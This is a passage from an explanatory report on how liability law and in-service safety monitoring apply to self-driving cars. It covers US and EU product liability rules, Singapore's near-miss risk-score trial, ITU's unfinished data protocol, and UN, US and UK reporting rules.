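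A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own specifications, such as a badly fitted sensor. With a design defect, the car works as specified but still creates an unreasonable risk. Errors in driving software will often be design defects, because every car with the same version has them. Most states judge designs by the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits. The victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk without a disproportionate loss of usefulness.

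The data could help show whether braking sooner would have avoided a collision. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 30 km/h when Molly first appears in its world model, 15 metres ahead, but the car starts braking only 4 metres before it reaches her. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 5 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 13 km/h. If it had started braking half a second after detecting her, it would have stopped nearly 6 metres short of her.

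This would be strong evidence that late braking caused the injury, but not that the design was defective. A car that braked hard for every pedestrian near a kerb could cause rear-end collisions. Molly's lawyers would therefore need data from many other drives to find out how often the alternative software would brake unnecessarily. If Molly never appeared in the world model, they would need the raw sensor data to find out whether better software could have recognised her.

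Other states use the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is dangerous in a way an ordinary consumer would not expect. The focus group's surveys are limited evidence of such expectations because they mainly concern what a car should do and record after a collision. A missing record may disappoint the public without having caused the injury. The surveys could be more relevant if the car's behaviour after the impact adds to the harm, as it did in San Francisco.

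The legal test for causation requires that Molly would not have been hurt "but for" the defect and that the link between the two is reasonably close. ITU expects the manufacturer to look for something that breaks the link, such as poor maintenance, a badly kept road or a cyberattack. A court would need service records and software logs, as well as data on the car's movements, to assess those explanations. In a negligence claim, the manufacturer might also blame Molly for running into the road. Her lawyers could reply that a child doing this is foreseeable and that a car unable to cope with it is unsafe.

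Much of this evidence would come out in discovery, when each side must answer written questions and hand over relevant documents. A manufacturer can object to overly broad requests, but it cannot withhold relevant material just because it is a trade secret. The usual compromise is a protective order, which limits who may see the information and how they may use it, and generally requires them to return it when the case ends. Molly might therefore win compensation using data that never reaches other developers or the public. If the parties settle before discovery, even her lawyers may never see it.

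Discovery also relies on the company finding and producing what it holds. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving a Tesla with its Autopilot assistance system switched on. The car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the record, then located it after their expert recovered data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately withholding it. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and held it liable for about $243 million, including punitive damages.

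### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The EU's 1985 product liability directive does not require proof of carelessness either, but the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and ITU argues that traffic rules and official approval help to set that standard. If a car runs a red light and injures someone, it is defective unless a special circumstance, such as a warning, made it unreasonable to expect the car to stop. Security camera footage could be enough to prove this, and the victim would not have to find out why the software failed.

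Molly's case would be harder if the car broke no traffic rule. Some lawyers have proposed asking whether the car drove as safely as a human, but ITU finds this test unsatisfactory because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average driver or the best one, or whether the comparison covers driving in general or the specific situation. The test might also allow human weaknesses that software need not have, such as slow reactions, and miss new risks such as hacking.

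ITU also opposes treating the vehicle and its software "driver" as separate products, because the victim would then have to work out whether a brake or the image recognition had failed. This would make compensation harder to obtain, although separate rules for the car and the AI driver, as Balcombe originally proposed, may be useful to regulators.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules. The main changes for a case like Molly's are these:

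| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a product | disputed | included, even if it runs in the cloud |
| Access to the company's evidence | left to national procedure | disclosure once the victim has presented a plausible claim |
| Proof of a defect | up to the victim, with any relief left to national law | up to the victim, but courts must presume a defect in certain situations |
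| Defects that arise after sale | the manufacturer can avoid liability | no such defence if the cause is software under the manufacturer's control |

Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They must also presume a defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents and hearings, and can order a company to present complex evidence in an understandable form, which a standard data format would make easier.

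The directive's preamble says a product should be presumed defective if it lacks the means to log information about its operation that EU or national law requires it to log. This gives legal force to part of what the focus group wanted, but manufacturers can still legally ignore its protocol. A company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If its car never stored whether it had classified Molly as a person, and no law required it to, the company has no classification to disclose. The missing record could still hurt the company, since it would have less evidence to rebut a presumption.

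These rights also depend on having someone to sue. If the car drove on without noticing the collision, Molly's family would first have to identify it, perhaps from camera footage or physical traces. The directive does not harmonise the rules for obtaining evidence from third parties, so whether the family could get data from a passing car or a roadside sensor depends on national law.

The new rules cover only products first placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Cars already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, so both systems will apply for years. A software update could bring an older car under the new rules. ITU had suggested that an update turning an assisted car into a self-driving one might create a new product, but it found no clear line for when this happens. The new directive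 treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied at the time of the modification, which can be made through software. If an update after the December date made an older car self-driving, a victim would have a good argument that the new rules applied.

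## Does continual monitoring make roads safer, and has the protocol been adopted?

Liability law compensates Molly after a collision, while the safety argument for continual monitoring is that it could prevent collisions like hers. Driving software nearly hits people far more often than it hits them, so counting near misses should reveal dangerous software sooner. Manufacturers can then fix it so that fewer people get hurt.

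The Dutch bus project COLUMBUSS illustrates why waiting for crashes is impractical. It planned to drive about 2.7 million kilometres in three years. At an illustrative rate of five deaths per billion kilometres, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.0135. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have an 87% chance of covering that distance without a death.

The first step in the argument has good support, at least for human drivers. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, Virginia Tech researchers put cameras and sensors in 100 cars for about a year and analysed 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. A follow-up by Guo and colleagues in 2010 found that near-crashes were useful for estimating crash risk, though estimates based on them tended to be too low.

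This relationship may not hold for software, because a monitor that relies on the vehicle's own perception cannot count near misses with people the vehicle doesn't detect.

There is some evidence that manufacturers fix problems before anyone gets hurt. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded driverless Waymo cars repeatedly passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo issued a software recall in December, although no child had been injured. But the evidence came from the buses rather than the cars, and the school district reported more violations after Waymo's first attempt at a fix. Monitoring has to continue after an update to check whether the update worked.

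No one has tested the whole chain from monitoring to safer roads. A test would need to compare similar fleets with and without this kind of monitoring, or crash rates before and after its introduction.

### Fewer crashes, but not because of the protocol

Driverless cars can have much lower crash rates than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries.

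These are outcomes, which matter more than any score calculated from near misses. But the study compares software with human drivers, not monitored software with unmonitored software. It cannot separate the effects of better sensors, constant attention, cautious driving and Waymo's own internal monitoring, any of which could explain the difference. It also did not test whether a shared data format or an outside monitor would reduce crashes further.

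### Singapore's risk score

FGAI4AD-03 contains the focus group's own practical evidence. The group gave up on implementing the protocol at its three sites, so it never tested the protocol there. The closest attempt was at CETRAN, a test centre for autonomous vehicles at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

CETRAN fitted a small electric Mitsubishi with a laser scanner and satellite positioning. A human drove while Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, identified and listed nearby road users and objects. CETRAN's program then calculated a risk score from that list. The list was in Apollo's own format, and ITU leaves the use of a standard format to future work.

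The program first decides how each road user or object is moving relative to the car, and then applies a suitable measure:

| Situation | Measure | Very safe | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| paths will cross | gap between their arrival times at the crossing point | over 3 s | under 1.5 s |
| car is following | time to collision, allowing for acceleration | over 5.5 s | under 2 s |
| moving side by side | sideways clearance | over 2 m | under 1 m |
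| passing something stationary | sideways clearance | over 1.5 m | under 0.5 m |

The program rates the risk of each encounter from 1 (very safe) to 4 (high). If the paths will cross but the car is still far away, the program lowers the rating. When it cannot calculate a time to collision for a car following another, it uses the distance between them relative to speed, based partly on Singapore's two-second rule.

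Next, the program adjusts for how severe a collision would be. Pedestrians and cyclists get more weight because they are more likely to die at a given impact speed. It then combines all the encounters at that moment:

total risk = highest risk + weight × sum of the other risks

The weight depends on the car's speed and the number of road users nearby. If a pedestrian has a risk of 4, two cars have risks of 2 and 1, and the weight is 10%, the total is 4 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 4.3. The total can't be lower than the highest single risk. CETRAN had earlier tried a weighted average, which hid the most dangerous encounter in one case by giving about 3.1 for three pedestrians at level 3 and an object at level 4.

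The weighted total has a different drawback, because harmless road users raise it. With the same invented weight of 0.1, 30 people who are all very safe would produce a total of 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9. CETRAN's scores on a crowded road were mostly much lower, so its real weights were presumably smaller. CETRAN wanted crowds to count because they demand more attention from the driver, but this makes it harder to compare a fleet in a city centre with one in a quiet suburb.

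CETRAN tried the method in two simulations and on two real drives:

| Test | Who or what drove | Average risk | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple simulation | a car on a fixed path | 1.83 | 4.08 |
| detailed simulation | Apollo | 1.20 | 4.0 |
| test track | a human | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| public roads in Jurong West | a human | 1.6 | 4.9 |

In both simulations, the car turned left while a pedestrian crossed the road it was entering. ITU attributes Apollo's better result to slowing down, which the car on the fixed path did not do. That is plausible, but the comparison was unfair because the simple simulation had two extra cars and its pedestrian moved at 9.7 km/h instead of 3 km/h.

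The test-track drive included two crossings meant to represent the Molly problem. In the first, the driver stopped courteously for the pedestrian; in the second, both were careless. The score fell when the car stopped, but ITU concedes that the score did not distinguish the two events well enough. This is a serious failure for a safety metric, whose main purpose is to tell careful driving from careless driving.

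The Jurong West drive lasted about 25 minutes around lunchtime. At times, 25 to 40 road users and objects were nearby, and Apollo made roughly 10,000 detections. Most of the drive was very safe, but interactions fell in the low-risk and high-risk bands about 12–13% of the time. That could be up to three minutes of elevated risk in an apparently ordinary drive, so many of these moments were probably not near misses in any useful sense.

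Some of the alarms had known causes. The method doesn't account for road layout or traffic rules, so it treated oncoming cars at a roundabout as on a collision course even though they were in their own lanes. Small errors in measured speed caused sudden jumps in the calculated risk. Apollo also misidentified a bus stop as a vehicle, mixed up the objects it was tracking, and failed to detect some pedestrians and dummies.

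The average was no better as a guide. It was 1.6 on both the test track and the public roads, even though the track test included a deliberately careless crossing. A few seconds of danger hardly affect the average of a long drive. ITU recommends looking at the average together with the maximum and the changes over time, which is sensible for an engineer studying one journey but difficult for a regulator comparing thousands of vehicles.

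CETRAN acknowledged most of these problems. It described the method as a proof of concept, said that the thresholds needed scientific validation, and published the data and video so that others could try to improve the method. The experiment shows that a program can calculate a continuous score from a list of perceived objects. It used a human driver, two short drives and no crash data, so it could not show that the score predicts crashes or that using it makes software safer.

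### London's cameras and the Dutch human benchmark

London's Smart Mobility Living Lab, which TRL runs, has more than 300 roadside cameras along 24 km of public roads. The cameras can record a pedestrian whom a passing vehicle fails to perceive, which nothing on Molly's quiet street could do. In one project, the team searched for cars braking harder than 5 metres per second squared with a pedestrian in view. It recreated these events in a simulator, where developers could test other software in the same situations. This is a practical way to turn near misses into safety tests, but ITU doesn't report that it led to any fixes or reduced crashes. The cameras also cover only a tiny part of London.

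COLUMBUSS planned to run automated buses in Groningen and the region around Rotterdam and The Hague. At first, a human would drive while the software made its own decisions without controlling the bus. A second program would score both. Once the software drove at least as well as the human drivers, it would drive the bus under supervision, and later with only passengers on board. If its performance got worse, the human would take over again.

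A human benchmark is easier to explain to the public than a distance threshold, but when software runs in the background, its decisions are never carried out, so nobody can observe their consequences. If the software would have pulled the bus out in front of a cyclist, the real bus stays where it is and nobody finds out how the cyclist would have reacted.

The scoring method, the Safety States Framework, forecasts the risk if a driver carries on as before, then measures how much the driver's response reduces that risk. In principle, this separates a dangerous situation from dangerous driving, which CETRAN's score does poorly. ITU reports that an earlier score for human drivers on simulators predicted their involvement in accidents. The version for automated vehicles had only been prototyped in a driving simulator and a slow-moving vehicle.

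FGAI4AD-03 nevertheless calls the framework promising in its summary and says that making it a standard would speed up the commercial use of automated vehicles. Kuipers, the report's editor, listed affiliations with Green Dino, which developed the technology, and robotTUNER, which had a Dutch patent on the assessment system and applications pending elsewhere. The report discloses the patent in its project description but not in its summary. The recommendation therefore deserves little weight without independent tests, particularly since the report says in its discussion that the three sites "have no proof of their concepts".

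### A standard that keeps missing its deadline

ITU could still turn the focus group's specification into a Recommendation, H.ADSDP-spec. The group's chairman submitted the case for this in October 2022 (ITU, *Draft A.1 justification for the new work item H.ADSDP-spec*, 2022). The UK's digital ministry and TIAA, a Chinese industry alliance for connected vehicles, supported the proposal.

ITU first planned to finish the protocol by December 2023, then moved the deadline to 2025. In August 2025, its work programme still listed the protocol as "under study", with Balcombe as editor and no update since September 2024. By then, responsibility had passed from Study Group 16 to its successor, Study Group 21, which ITU says will continue the focus group's work.

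H.ADSDP-spec does not appear to have made much progress since. It was not among the 12 draft Recommendations that working parties of Study Group 21 sent for final approval in March 2026, according to ITU (2026), or the 46 that the full study group sent forward in July, listed in a second summary by ITU (2026). The July meeting dropped eight other projects but not this one, so it is most likely still pending.

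The delay came despite progress on other vehicle standards. At the same July meeting, the team responsible for H.ADSDP-spec completed draft standards on voice assistants, automated parking and detecting distracted drivers. Its working party will meet again on 17 December 2026. H.ADSDP-spec is not among the six drafts the agenda lists as possibly ready for approval, though the agenda leaves room for others.

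### What regulators ask for instead

Regulators have gone ahead with their own rules, which differ in how they treat near misses:

| Rules | What companies report | To whom | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | safety-relevant events in service | the national authority responsible for the vehicle | they can, but there is no shared threshold |
| US federal order, as amended in June 2025 | specified crashes | the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | no |
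| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | information required as a condition of authorisation | the government | regulations can include them |

The UN adopted two parallel sets of rules because countries approve cars in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover automated driving systems, not ordinary driver assistance. They make manufacturers responsible for monitoring after approval, which is the principle the focus group argued for. However, a manufacturer can follow them without using the group's protocol.

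Regulators are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they spent much of 2026 on a guidance document that covers in-service monitoring and reporting, and met in Sydney in October to plan a second phase of work, with its first session scheduled for December in The Hague. A common definition of a near miss would make reports from different manufacturers much easier to compare.

The UN rules also expand the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the "black box" that Balcombe criticised for recording little more than who or what was in control. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft that made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event (58 metres of travel at 30 km/h) to seven seconds after it.

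For Molly, this could be more useful than the protocol's list of objects, because a camera may capture a child whom the software failed to recognise. But a car that doesn't detect a light impact may not save the images. Images that stay in the vehicle can also help investigate a collision, but they do not give a regulator a running count of near misses.

ITU's documented influence on these rules is limited. It presented the specification and the demonstrator report to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in January 2023. In its report of the session, quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the working party described the protocol as including a list of data that could be used to monitor automated vehicles. This shows that regulators knew about the protocol, but it doesn't show that they adopted any of it. The regulators had their own expert groups on automated driving and data recorders.

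The US order is narrower, but its data is easier to define. Companies must tell NHTSA about certain crashes if an automated driving system, or an assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report the most serious cases within five days, including any in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

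The company would therefore have to report Molly's collision if it found out about it, but not a near miss of a few centimetres or a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA can investigate such behaviour and demand more data, as it did with Waymo, but it first has to learn of the problem from someone else. The regulator can also learn little about risk from crash reports unless it knows how far each fleet has driven, and the order does not require companies to report total mileage.

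The UK plans a broader scheme. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish annual reports, and lets it require companies to collect and share data. The Act leaves the details to regulations, which will have to define near misses if they cover them. The full system is planned for the second half of 2027.

Balcombe worked on the UK's monitoring scheme, and TRL contributed to both the British preparations and ITU's demonstrator report, so ideas may have passed between the two in either direction. Chapman completed the minimum dataset proposal for the UK's Department for Transport in June 2022, three months before ITU's group approved its specification, so the proposal cannot have been based on the final specification.

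Under the Act, automated vehicles should also be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already used almost the same words to define careless driving by humans, so the resemblance to the standard that Balcombe's alliance proposed in 2019 is not evidence of ITU's influence.
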